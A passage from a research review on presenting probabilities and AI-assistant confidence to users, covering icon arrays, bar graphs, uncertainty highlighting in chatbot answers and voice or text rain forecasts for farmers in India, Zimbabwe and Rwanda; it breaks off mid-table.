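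Icon arrays can also replace arithmetic when people compare two risks. In the drug example from the previous section, many people compared only the 5 deaths among treated patients with the 80 among untreated ones. In a pair of icon arrays, black circles mark these deaths and fill a twentieth of the treated group's grid of 100 and a tenth of the untreated group's grid of 800. A reader can compare the black share of each grid and see, without doing any division, that the drug halves the risk. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues attribute the benefit to showing the people who died separately from those who did not, which keeps the total visible.

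When an assistant gives its confidence in one answer, the user has only one number to interpret and no unequal totals to compare. The large benefits that researchers have found for comparisons may therefore not apply.

### Low and high numeracy in the United States and Germany

The drug example comes from a study by Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Mirta Galesic of nationally representative samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans. Everyone read the numbers, and half also saw two icon arrays. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if a participant's estimates of deaths with and without the drug implied a risk reduction of exactly 50%, the true figure.

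| What participants saw | Wrong, low numeracy | Wrong, high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only, groups of equal size | 56% | 6% |
| Numbers only, groups of different sizes | 74% | 26% |
| Numbers and icon arrays, groups of different sizes | 42% | 15% |

The arrays cut errors by 32 percentage points among people with low numeracy and by 11 points among those with high numeracy. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues conclude that arrays are especially helpful to the less numerate. That is true in percentage points, but in relative terms both groups made a little over 40% fewer errors. Less numerate people with the arrays still made more errors than highly numerate people without them.

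The table also shows results for a simpler remedy, giving both risks out of the same total. Equal totals without a picture worked better than arrays with unequal totals for highly numerate people, while the arrays worked better for less numerate people. An assistant can easily combine equal totals with an array.

Pictures may also help people who read in a second language. Garcia-Retamero and Mandeep Dhami gave 96 Polish immigrants in the United Kingdom the same kind of problem, in either Polish or English. Participants neglected the totals more when they read in English, and icon arrays improved their accuracy more in English than in Polish. The researchers suspect that people reading in English ignored the text and relied on the picture. If so, an assistant that answers a Chichewa speaker in English should make sure the picture makes sense without its caption.

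### Bar graphs

The comparison was with numbers alone, so none of this shows that the icons themselves are what helps. A bar that is 70% full also shows the total. In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 407 Americans to one of the two formats. Both showed how many of 100 patients had a major stroke or died within five years of each of three treatments for a blocked neck artery. Participants then said which treatment had the highest chance of a stroke, which had the lowest, and which was worst for stroke and death together.

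Of the people who saw icon arrays, 61% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 59% of those who saw bars. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with high and low skills, based on seven questions about numbers and graphs. Among people with high skills, 82% answered everything correctly with icons and 73% with bars. Among those with low skills, 40% did so with icons and 45% with bars. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The "low" group also included anyone who missed at least one of the seven questions, so many could probably read a graph quite well.

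Scalia and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey by Marie-Anne Durand and others of people enrolled in Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Respondents understood risks significantly better from bar graphs than from icon arrays, and preferred bar graphs. This result deserves weight because few studies in this field include many people with limited education or skills.

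Bars may work better when there is a lot to compare. In the stroke study, six bars, each with a number on top, conveyed the same information as three grids with 300 icons in three colours. Two-thirds of participants preferred the bars, mostly because they found them easier to read. A third of those who preferred the icons said they were more informative because, unlike the bars, they also showed the people who neither had a stroke nor died. An assistant that says "70%" has only one probability to show, so an icon array would not have the clutter that put people off in the study.

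### Ten icons or a hundred

*How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) compared seven formats in an online survey of 858 people in the United Kingdom, mostly parents. Each person saw either words, pie charts, bar charts, or icon arrays made of 10 or 100 figures or circles. Participants who saw the array of 100 figures picked the larger of two risks correctly 97.5% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 95.8% for the next best format. The sample was 86% university-educated, so almost everyone could read every format, and too few participants had low numeracy to test whether the formats affected them differently.

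People compared small risks more accurately when they saw a hundred figures instead of ten. Asked whether 2 in 100 or 4 in 100 was larger, 15% of people who saw ten figures chose wrongly, compared with 2% of those who saw a hundred. Ten figures can show such risks only by filling in part of one figure. The few participants with the lowest numeracy scores tended to prefer the ten figures, although people like them did better with a hundred. If an assistant let users choose their own format, some could therefore choose one that they understand less well.

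### Moving and scattered icons

Animating a picture might draw attention to the part that matters. *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) tested eight animated arrays and two still ones on 4,198 American internet users. Participants imagined choosing between two equally effective treatments for thyroid cancer. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but the better choice caused mouth and throat problems in 14%, compared with 16% for the other.

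Some arrays filled in one icon at a time. Others scattered the filled icons across the grid, shuffled them repeatedly, or gathered them into a block. The table shows how many people correctly identified the treatment that caused more mouth and throat problems.

| Array | Lower numeracy | Higher numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Still, icons grouped | 47% | 65% |
| Grouped, filled one at a time | 55% | 70% |
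| Still, icons scattered | 45% | 56% |
| Scattered, user presses a button to shuffle | 35% | 49% |

None of the animated arrays did significantly better than the still, grouped array, and those that shuffled the icons did clearly worse. Among more numerate people, the share who chose the better treatment fell from 85% with the still array to 68% when they had to shuffle the icons. Less numerate people chose correctly about three-quarters of the time whichever array they saw. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that more numerate people tend to count the icons, and that the movement stopped them from doing so.

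Filling the icons one at a time did no harm, which is convenient for chatbots because they often display an answer piece by piece as they produce it. More worryingly, fewer than half of the less numerate participants spotted the higher risk even in the static array, since 16 filled blocks look much like 14. If a small difference matters to a decision, the assistant should say which option is safer as well as draw the difference.

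### Matching the picture to the task

Designers scatter the filled figures in an icon array to suggest that the illness could strike anyone, since figures in a neat block look as if someone had selected them. Earlier studies found that scattering does convey randomness but makes it harder to see how large the risk is. The better arrangement depends on whether the reader needs to understand the randomness or the size of the risk.

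The effect of pictures depends on the task. The large gains in the United States and Germany came from a task that required a calculation, but when people only had to say which of two risks was larger, most formats did about equally well. The Making Numbers Meaningful reviews by Ancker and colleagues organise the whole literature by task, and their conclusions on number formats were firmer for some tasks than for others. It would be a mistake to apply a single ranking of words, numbers and graphs to every message.

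A farmer deciding whether to move the maize has to judge whether the chance of rain is above a threshold. None of these medical studies tested that directly. An array might help if it also marked the threshold, for example with a line after the second circle and the words "move the maize if the filled circles pass this line". The assistant would have to know the farmer's costs to place the line.

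### Graph literacy

People's graph literacy, or how well they read charts, limits how much a picture can help them. Yasmina Okan and colleagues gave 168 people the 13-question test mentioned earlier and split them into two groups at the middle score. They then solved a version of the drug problem in which the drug cut deaths by 80%. Garcia-Retamero and colleagues report the results.

| Correct answers | Low graph literacy | High graph literacy |
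|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48% | 51% |
| Numbers and icon arrays | 64% | 87% |

The two groups did about equally well with numbers alone, so the high scorers were not simply better at the problem. With the picture, the high scorers gained 36 percentage points and the low scorers gained 16. But half of this sample scored 10 or more out of 13, and people who have rarely seen a chart might gain nothing. Scalia and colleagues cite an estimate that a third of American adults have low graph literacy.

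People who struggle with numbers may also struggle with pictures. In a study of 1,717 people described below, numeracy and graph literacy scores had a correlation of 0.38, so the two skills tend to go together, but many people have one without the other. A user who dislikes percentages, for example, may understand an array at once. Users who are weak at both skills need the most help and probably get the least from an array. For people with low graph literacy, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues suggest analogies or training. Analogies did not improve decisions in the loan experiments, so a short explanation is the more promising choice. The interviewers in Malawi explained what a bean stood for before asking any questions, and an assistant could explain what each symbol stands for the first time it uses an array.

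### Pictures of doubt about the probability

A chance of "60 to 80%" is harder to draw than 70%, because some of the icons are neither clearly filled nor clearly empty. In *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021) tested three ways of drawing such a range with 1,300 UK residents. Participants read a fictional genetic report for a woman with an altered BRCA1 gene, which raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. It said, for example, that about 2 to 5 out of 8 women like her develop ovarian cancer. Some people read only the text. Others also saw eight female figures, of which two were black and three empty. Depending on the version, the three in between were grey, faded from black to grey, or were black with arrows marking the ends of the range.

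The three versions of the array did about equally well. Any array raised the average score for remembering the figures from 3.15 to 3.75 out of 8, compared with text alone. The effect on understanding the main messages was smaller. For example, scores on whether breast cancer was the more likely of the two rose from 2.71 to 2.89 out of 4. People who had not finished secondary school benefited most on two of the three main messages, but this finding was exploratory.

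During the design interviews, one person thought the grey figures were women who had not had treatment. The arrows avoided that mistake but made breast cancer seem slightly more likely than the text alone did, perhaps because the uncertain figures were solid black. Recchia and colleagues did not ask whether people understood that the number was uncertain, so an array could have improved memory without conveying the uncertainty. They cite an earlier study in which more people understood imprecision from a verbal description than from an array with a gradient.

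In *Communicating Uncertainties About the Effects of Medical Interventions Using Different Display Formats*, McDowell and Kause (2021) showed 1,717 online participants information about two invented allergy drugs in a table, a bar graph or an icon array, and asked how certain it seemed. Some participants saw a single figure, such as 40 out of 100 people having a strong reaction. Others saw either a range of 30 to 50, two studies that found 30 and 50, or a statement that there was too little evidence for an estimate. Participants then gave their best estimate for 100 new patients.

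The type of display made no detectable difference to any outcome. People's estimates varied more with their graph literacy. For each extra correct answer on a four-question graph literacy test, estimates were about 1.9 percentage points closer to the typical answer, while switching between displays changed them by about 0.1 points.

The study also suggests that most people read a range as its midpoint. About 65% of those who saw a range answered with the midpoint, and another 11% were within five points of it. Only 6% chose the top and 6% the bottom. Based on the published averages, the communication error around the midpoint was about 0.009, half of the 0.018 estimated for the word "likely". Most of the error around the midpoint came from a few people whose answers were far off. Participants could still see the display when they answered, and two-thirds had a degree, so a farmer on the phone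 would probably do worse.

People who saw a range rated the information as no less certain than people who saw a single number did. McDowell and Kause find this reassuring, since it means a doctor can be open about uncertainty without losing trust. It is also a problem for an assistant, because if users rate "30 to 50" as just as certain as "40", they have no reason to look for a better source when the range is wide.

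Leaving out the estimate was worse. People who read that there was too little evidence rated the information as less certain, but half of them still guessed that the drug would prevent at least 20 reactions per 100 people. A farmer who hears that nobody has tested a spray on beans may assume that it works. The assistant should add that the spray could do nothing or damage the crop.

### Dots for arrival times

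A picture can show the whole spread of values that an uncertain quantity might take, such as the time a bus will arrive or the millimetres of rain to expect. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) proposed a phone display called a quantile dotplot, which places, say, 20 dots along a time line, each standing for a 1-in-20 chance. If two dots lie to the left of the seven-minute mark, a passenger who takes seven minutes to reach the stop has a 10% chance of missing the bus. The dotplot reverses the method in which villagers spread beans over intervals to show what income they expected.

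In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018), participants chose when to leave for a bus and earned more for choosing well. With a 50-dot plot, their choices earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, about 5 percentage points more than with a bare arrival time. The dots also did better than written statements of uncertainty, whose success depended on which probability they gave. Each statement answered only one question, while the dots let passengers look up the risk for their own departure time. That flexibility helps little when a user has a yes-or-no question. The participants could also practise the same decision many times, unlike a farmer with one crop.

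### When one figure covers many claims

Suppose a farmer asks how to treat beans for aphids, and the assistant names a spray, a dose, a time of day and a waiting period before harvest. It is 95% sure of each except the dose, of which it is 50% sure. Its average confidence is about 84%, and the chance that all four are right, if the errors are independent, is 0.95³ × 0.5, or about 43%. The farmer can't tell from either figure that the dose is the part to check.

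A language model produces text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each one, so software can mark the doubtful parts of an answer by colouring the words with the lowest probabilities. If a word consists of two pieces with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and the word gets an uncertainty of 40%. But this measures how predictable the word was, which may have little to do with whether the claim is true. If the model divides the probability between "apply" and "spray", both words get a low probability, though either would be correct. The model may also assign a high probability to the wrong dose.

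*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty. Its 192 participants each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions after reading answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty, and another quarter saw one percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. The third group saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw doubtful words shaded in red. Everyone could click on links in the answer or search the web.

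| Uncertainty shown for | Same answer as the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Colouring the words raised people's agreement with the AI by about six points both when it was right and when it was wrong, so the colours did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure users, perhaps because a few red words make the rest of the text seem reliable. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what to check, but others found them distracting.

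People who saw the diagram agreed with the AI no more often, but they checked its answers less. They clicked on 0.32 links per question, compared with 0.56 in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran 0.25 web searches, compared with 0.34. (The published tables give clicks as percentages, but one interval runs above 100%, so the click figures are probably average counts.) People apparently treated the diagram's arguments and percentages as a check, although these came from the same model as the answer.

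Less checking did not lower accuracy, which was similar in all four groups. The people who saw the diagram searched the web about twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they may have skipped some of the less useful searches. Checking often failed on these questions anyway. One participant who described verifying everything carefully got half of the answers right. A display that discourages checking could do real harm when checking is easy, as it is for a farmer who can confirm a dose in a minute by reading the spray's label.

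The displays differed in how they looked and how they estimated uncertainty, as well as in their level of detail, so the experiment compares three realistic designs and does not isolate the effect of detail. The researchers did not calibrate the uncertainty estimates. Nearly all the participants had a degree and were already wary of AI answers. People with less education might rely on the colours more, or be more confused by them.

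### From marking doubt to managing it

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, argue that pointing out doubtful passages is not enough, because users also have to decide which ones matter and what to do about them. They first watched 12 daily chatbot users read long answers and mark whatever seemed doubtful. The readers marked single dates, whole paragraphs and pairs of contradictory sentences. They tended to check names and numbers by searching the web, but asked the model again when something was vague. They did not want to see every doubt at once, and several asked for the least reliable parts first.

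U-Lens, built by Mei and colleagues, highlights doubtful passages and lists them in order of priority. Clicking on one opens a card that explains the problem and suggests a next step, such as searching for a source or asking the language model to clarify. A statistical model uses the language model's word probabilities and the type of passage to estimate the chance that the facts support each passage, and the passages least likely to be supported come first. The researchers trained and tested this statistical model on separate sets drawn from 7,059 passages in 150 answers. Another AI with web access had marked each passage as supported or not. Using these labels makes the ranking better grounded than raw word probabilities, but the second AI's mistakes carry over into the ranking.

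Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 then used U-Lens and a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only a limited number of statements. With U-Lens, they checked more efficiently, chose passages in greater need of checking, and found the task less tiring.

Both displays used the same reliability estimates, so the improvement probably came from how U-Lens organised them. The experiment cannot show whether the ranking, the explanations or the suggested actions made the difference. The participants were also young, regular chatbot users who had been told to check the text. A farmer who wants a quick answer may never open a panel of warnings, and reading the cards takes more literacy than reading the answer.

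### Small screens and text-only chats

An assistant can type ten circles, such as ●●●●●●●○○○, in almost any chat message, with "7 out of 10" beside them for users whose phone reads messages aloud or can't display the symbols. A bar typed from ten blocks takes the same space but is harder to count. A 3% risk needs a grid of 100 circles, which works on a phone as an image but is clumsy as text. A standard text message holds 160 plain characters but only 70 if it includes a symbol such as ●, so the grid would run over two messages and might lose its shape.

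Ranges and distributions are harder to show in a plain message. An assistant could type ●●●●●●◐◐○○ for "6 to 8 out of 10", but a grey figure confused someone looking at a carefully designed report, and a half-filled circle without a key would probably confuse more people. A range is probably clearer in words. Dot displays of arrival times were made for phones, but they need a labelled axis, so an assistant would have to send them as images.

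A text-only chat can't show coloured words, and a touchscreen has no pointer to hover over a word to see its percentage. The diagram of arguments and the U-Lens panel both need a large screen. An assistant could still put the most important doubt first and say what to do about it. In the aphid example, it could write, "I'm least sure about the dose. Read the label before you mix the spray." This directs the farmer to the one claim out of four that is as likely to be wrong as right. None of these experiments compared a warning like this with a highlighted answer.

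## Spoken and text messages for people who read little

A farmer with a basic phone can't see an icon array or coloured words, and hears a spoken "7 out of 10" only once, perhaps in a noisy market. A text message stays on the phone, but someone who reads little needs a neighbour or a child to read it aloud. The assistant may also handle the farmer's language poorly in both speech and text. The local word for "likely" may mean different things to different people, but almost every language has words for seven and ten.

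More than twenty years ago, forecasters first tried giving the odds of rain to farmers who read little. The forecasters' experience is the closest available evidence on how a phone assistant should express uncertainty to similar users.

### Chance games and workshops in Zimbabwe

*Evaluating the value of seasonal climate forecasts for subsistence farmers* describes a project that Patt ran in Zimbabwe with Pablo Suarez and Chiedza Gwata. They first wanted to know whether farmers could understand a probabilistic forecast. The paper reports that almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities played gambling games while the researchers studied how they responded to probabilities. Such games are more relevant to AI assistants than bead counting, because players are given a probability and have to act on it.

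The team then held short workshops before the planting seasons. The science journalist Janet Raloff reports that the organisers picked the attendees at random from several villages. The organisers explained the government's rain forecast, why it was uncertain, and how farmers might plant in response. Patt considers this participatory approach the main reason farmers used the forecasts.

The effect on harvests is less clear. According to a Boston University release, republished by NASA Earth Observatory, the workshops raised yields by 9.4% over two years and by 18.7% in a good year. But Patt compares farmers who used the forecast with farmers who did not, measuring both against their own past yields. Farmers were chosen by lottery to attend the workshops, but they decided for themselves whether to use the forecast. Those who did may have had more money for seed that year, and would then have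 harvested more anyway.

The workshops also combined an explanation, a discussion and planting advice, and farmers could ask questions, as respondents could in the Malawi bean survey. Their success therefore doesn't show that a recorded message would work. Patt notes that events in Zimbabwe after the 1997–98 season suggested that a single perceived error could lower trust in forecasts for years.

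### Rain forecasts by voice call in Karnataka

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied a service that phones coffee farmers in the Indian state of Karnataka every five days with a recorded rain forecast. The nonprofit Precision Development (PxD) and the Coffee Board of India run the service. The study covered 27,120 farmers, with some villages receiving forecasts that included probabilities and others receiving only an expected amount of rain. PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers* gives examples of both. One message began, "There is a 60% chance of 1 inch or more rain", and then gave the median amount. The other gave only the expected amount, 1.3 inches.

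According to PxD, farmers who heard the odds trusted the service more, were more likely to make it their main source of forecasts, and had expectations closer to the forecast. PxD designed the service and gives no figures for these differences. The farmers were also fairly well educated, since 47% of the users of the existing advice line had reached higher secondary school. The result is encouraging for spoken percentages, but it provides little evidence about people who can't match 10% with 1 out of 10.

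Before the service began, 1,212 farmers played a game in which they advised a coffee grower whether to irrigate. The forecast gave a randomly chosen chance of rain, from 10% to 90%. At 10%, about 13% of farmers changed the decision they had made without a forecast, and each extra 10 points raised that share by roughly 6.6 points. So farmers responded to the size of the chance, though about half as strongly when the decision was whether to apply fertiliser.

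#### The voice

Speech software didn't handle Kannada, the local language, well enough for the calls. PxD's *Precision Forecasting* (2025) describes the system engineers built instead, which stitches pieces of audio into a message for each farmer's location. Giving every chance out of ten would suit this method. Recordings of the numbers one to nine would cover every forecast except "never" and "always", and a native speaker could check them in a few minutes.

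A drawback of stitched audio is that the voice sounds equally sure whichever number it reads out, whereas a person saying "five out of ten" might hesitate or sound doubtful. An assistant could add a pause, but a listener on a bad line might take it for a fault, so it is safer to put the doubt into words. PxD's eleven-week trial, *PaddyAI A/B test comparing engagement metrics for AI-enabled IVR advisories*, compares human and AI-generated voices in advice calls and asks farmers what they remember, but it doesn't vary how certain the voice sounds across its three groups.

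Listeners may also hang up early, so the chance should come near the beginning of the message. PxD reports that over 70% of farmers answered the calls, and 77% of those surveyed said they listened to the whole message.

#### Trust after a false alarm

Farmers answered fewer calls after the service predicted rain and none fell. Surendra and colleagues put the drop at 15%, while PxD's *Lab-in-the-field and Weather Forecast Service Experiment with Coffee Farmers* gives 4.5% for the same service. Both farmers who heard the odds and those who heard a single figure reacted this way.

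Surendra and colleagues explain the reaction with a model in which trust is a number between 0 and 1:

new belief = (1 − trust) × old belief + trust × forecast.

In the model, a farmer who thinks the chance of rain is 30%, hears a forecast of 70% and has a trust of 0.5 in the forecasts ends up at 50%. Trust then rises or falls depending on whether the farmer considers each forecast correct, and early forecasts count most. With the values that Surendra and colleagues use to illustrate the model, an error cuts trust from 0.5 to 0.4 if it comes in the first forecast, but only to 0.49 if it comes in the tenth. The data fit this pattern, since farmers whose first forecasts were accurate reacted about a third less to later errors.

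This is a serious problem for a calibrated assistant. The researchers count a forecast as wrong if it gave rain at least a 50% chance and no rain came, and many farmers probably do too. By that standard, perfectly calibrated 70% forecasts are "wrong" three times in ten. If a farmer's first five forecasts all give 70%, the chance that rain follows every one is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. About five in six such farmers would therefore see one or more "errors" in their first five forecasts, even though the assistant was perfectly calibrated.

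PxD tried to prepare farmers for this with six extra calls, one every two weeks, explaining that an 80% chance means rain "8 out of 10 times", which is very likely but not guaranteed. Surendra and colleagues found that the calls softened the reaction to false alarms but also made farmers about 3% less likely to answer the phone, probably because they were tired of calls. PxD describes the effects as muted. An assistant would do better to include a brief explanation in the forecast itself.

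### India's monsoon text messages

In a 2024 forecasting pilot, India's agriculture ministry texted 9.45 million farmers in five states. About 0.85 million of them, in the state of Telangana, received a forecast of when the monsoon would start, according to PxD's *Weather Forecast Dissemination 2024*. PxD's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes this forecast as a likely date within a nine-day range. In a phone survey, 90% of farmers found the pilot's messages useful for planting decisions, though this doesn't show that they understood the messages.

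In 2025 the ministry sent weekly texts to 38 million farmers in 13 states. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the forecasting system behind them. The system combined two AI weather models with more than a century of rainfall records to estimate the chance that lasting rains would begin in each of the next four weeks. One of the AI models was overconfident on its own, but combining the sources produced calibrated probabilities.

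PxD led the design of the messages and tested several rounds of wording with farmers (PxD, 2025). Aitken and colleagues say that focus groups helped to make the probabilities easier to understand, and the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence Is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change* reports that farmers liked to know the odds. None of these accounts includes the final text, so designers elsewhere can't learn from them whether the largest programme of its kind used percentages, counts or words.

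#### Which years to count

The system also shows how much the choice of reference class matters. Suppose it is 26 June, at about 18 degrees north, and the rains have not begun. They began in the following week in only 9% of all past years, mostly because they had usually started already. Among years when they were this late, the figure is 42%. A farmer can see that the fields are dry, so the second figure is the useful one. The phrase "In 10 years like this" would mislead unless the message made clear that it meant years when the rains were already late.

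In 2025 the monsoon reached India eight days early and then stalled for more than two weeks, which the forecasts predicted. Local timing was harder to get right. In 7 of the 28 areas that received messages, the rains had begun before the first message went out. In another five, a forecast of their arrival came one to three days after they had started. Farmers can easily notice errors like these, which may reduce their trust in an assistant more than a wrong probability would.

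#### Effects and later versions

The effects of the 2025 messages are still unknown. The economist Michael Kremer, a co-founder of PxD, said they would probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent, but he said this before the planned surveys of how farmers had responded. In an earlier experiment in about 250 villages, farmers changed their planting plans after receiving a monsoon forecast a month ahead.

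A randomised trial in the Indian state of Odisha compares 57 district subdivisions where farmers received voice calls as well as texts with 61 where they received only texts. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes surveys of 1,007 and 1,051 farmers but reports no results. Harigaya's *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (2025) lists understanding of probabilities among the outcomes. The trial could show whether hearing a forecast helps people who have also received it in writing, but not whether odds work better than a simple date.

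Farmers in Telangana can now get AI monsoon forecasts on WhatsApp as text, voice notes or images, according to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*. For people who read little, a voice note works better than a phone call because they can replay it, but they need a smartphone to receive it.

### A chatbot in rural Rwanda

Unlike a forecasting service, which prepares the answer to one question and can calibrate it in advance, a chatbot has to answer whatever people ask. The charity GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, offered 832 recipients in rural Rwanda a ChatGPT-powered assistant on WhatsApp. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* covers the messages they sent between November 2025 and April 2026, about 25 per person. They asked about the assistant itself ("Who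 are you that you answer me?"), market prices, marriages and sick children.

GiveDirectly found that language models' support for Kinyarwanda was inconsistent and often poor. Voice notes were the natural choice for people who read little, but they were slow and unreliable. The assistant also had much less information about villages than about the capital. The report does not mention whether the assistant ever told people how uncertain its answers were. It measured uptake and usability, but not how often the answers were right or whether people believed them.

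An assistant can mishear a spoken question, and the model's own confidence may not account for this. Suppose an assistant hears 80% of spoken questions correctly, answers 90% of those correctly, and gets every misheard question wrong. It is then right 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If it says "9 out of 10", it overstates its reliability to people who have to speak because they can't type. Repeating the question back before answering would catch some of these errors. Developers should also calculate the "out of 10" figure from spoken questions in the user's language, just as they need separate records for English and Chichewa.

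*Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* (Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia, 2026) argues that farmers who help design advice apps need a basic understanding of what the apps can and can't do. A spoken statement of confidence could teach users some of this with each answer, if the count it gives is accurate.

### Advice or odds

Many people who phone for a forecast want to know what to do, and the odds may distract them. The Zimbabwean workshops offered planting strategies along with the forecast, and PxD tried to make its messages "actionable". For someone who struggles with numbers, "move your maize today" is also much easier to understand than "7 out of 10".

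Aitken and colleagues reply that the right action depends on things the forecaster doesn't know. A farmer whose livelihood depends on the crop may decide not to plant if there is a 30% chance of a false start to the rains, while one with a secure job elsewhere may go ahead. Aitken and colleagues prove that if a forecast is calibrated, no farmer does worse on average with the probability than with a yes-or-no message made from it, because a farmer who knows the probability can still act as the simpler message would have suggested.

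Two farmers each have maize worth 100 drying in the open, and both hear that the chance of rain is 70%. One has family at home to help, so moving the maize would cost 20. The other would have to give up several days' paid work, worth 80, to move it.

| | Family at home | Paid work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving the maize | 20 | 80 |
| Average loss from leaving it out | 70 | 70 |
| Better choice | Move it | Leave it |

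If the assistant tells everyone to move the maize, it saves the first farmer 50 and costs the second 10. If it tells everyone to leave it, the first farmer loses 50.

The proof assumes that people understand the probability and use it correctly, which is the very thing in doubt here. Suppose the two kinds of farmer are equally common. If everyone acts correctly on the odds, the average cost is 45, compared with 50 if everyone follows the advice to move. But farmers who misread the odds and make the wrong choice pay 75 on average. If a share e of each kind does this, the average cost is

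45 + 30e,

which is less than 50 only if e is below one in six. If just one farmer in ten has the costly move, the limit falls to about one in fifty. So plain advice is better when nearly everyone faces the same choice or when many people would misread the odds, and the odds are better when costs differ widely and people understand them.

People differ in more than their costs. In an example from Aitken and colleagues, a farmer earns 100 in a normal year and nothing in a drought, but with insurance would have 81 in a normal year and 16 in a drought. When the chance of drought is 50%, insurance lowers average income from 50 to 48.5, so an assistant that considered only average income would advise against it. But the farmer may sensibly pay a little to avoid having nothing. If wellbeing equals the square root of income, insurance raises average wellbeing from 5 to 6.5.

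The Karnataka service includes a direct test of this dispute. The AEA RCT Registry entry *Weather Forecasts, Advisory and Farmer Belief Formation* describes five groups of villages, which receive odds alone, a single figure alone, odds with farming advice, a single figure with farming advice, or no forecast. Surendra and colleagues leave the comparison between these groups to a companion paper.

Unlike a mass text message, an assistant can ask questions. The answer to "Would moving the maize cost you nearly as much as losing it?" is enough to tell the two farmers apart. But some people won't be able to put a price on family labour, and others may not want to discuss their income with a machine. In those cases, the assistant can give the odds together with advice that depends on the farmer's situation.

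### The rain forecast as a spoken message

For the farmer with maize in the open, such a message could run as follows.

> This is the rain forecast for the next three days. Out of 10 times like this, it rained 7 times. It stayed dry 3 times, so it may stay dry even if you prepare. If your maize is worth much more than the work of moving it, it makes sense to move it today. If it is worth only a little more than the work, it makes sense to leave it. To hear this again, press 1.

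The message gives the period first because a listener who misses it may apply the chance to each day. The second sentence gives the count, before an impatient listener hangs up. The third gives the remainder, so the farmer knows in advance that a dry spell would not mean the forecast was wrong. Stating the remainder also takes the place of the three beans that Malawian respondents could still see in the cup.

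The vagueness of "much more" and "nearly as much" does little harm, because a farmer who can't tell which one applies probably has a moving cost near 70, where the two choices cost about the same. Anyone who wants more help could hear the decision as a count: "Would you rather pay for the move 10 times, or lose the maize 7 times?" The farmer with family at home would compare 200 with 700, and the one with paid work would compare 800 with 700. The question uses no percentages, but some listeners will need help with the multiplication.

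The count, "7 times rain, 3 times dry", is also short enough to repeat to a neighbour. Surendra and colleagues found that 79% of the service's surveyed users shared its forecasts with others. Neighbours may well still turn the count into "it will rain", as Italian journalists did with percentages.

A text version might read, "Rain next 3 days: 7 of 10 times like this it rained, 3 stayed dry. Move maize today if losing it would cost you much more than the work." At 136 characters, this fits in one message in English. A message that uses a script such as Devanagari or Kannada, or a symbol like ●, can hold only 70 characters, so the advice would probably need a second message. The forecast and dates should then go in the first, in case the messages arrive in the wrong order or the second never comes.

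The same form works for the assistant's confidence in its own answer, but the suggested action is different. If a farmer asks whether a spray is safe on beans, the assistant could say, "Out of 10 answers like this, 7 were right and 3 were wrong, so ask someone to read you the label before you spray."

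## What users believe and do after an AI states its confidence

A statement such as "out of 10 answers like this, 7 were right" is useful only if it changes what the farmer believes about the answer and, where necessary, what the farmer does. Several studies have measured beliefs, actions or both among people using AI. Most participants were American adults who took part online, and hardly any studies recorded participants' numeracy.

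### The model's confidence and the user's

When an assistant states no confidence, users have to judge an answer by how it reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 native English speakers in the United States do this. Each participant read 40 questions with an AI's answer, usually followed by an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right (the received probability). The researchers compared this estimate with the model's own confidence, which participants could not see. For multiple-choice questions, that confidence was the probability that GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, an older Google model, assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, GPT-4o mini answered and then rated its answer as true or false, and the researchers used the probability it assigned to "true".

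The table also includes results for explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, which the researchers simulated as described below.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Users, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one** | | | |
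| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Users, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Users, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

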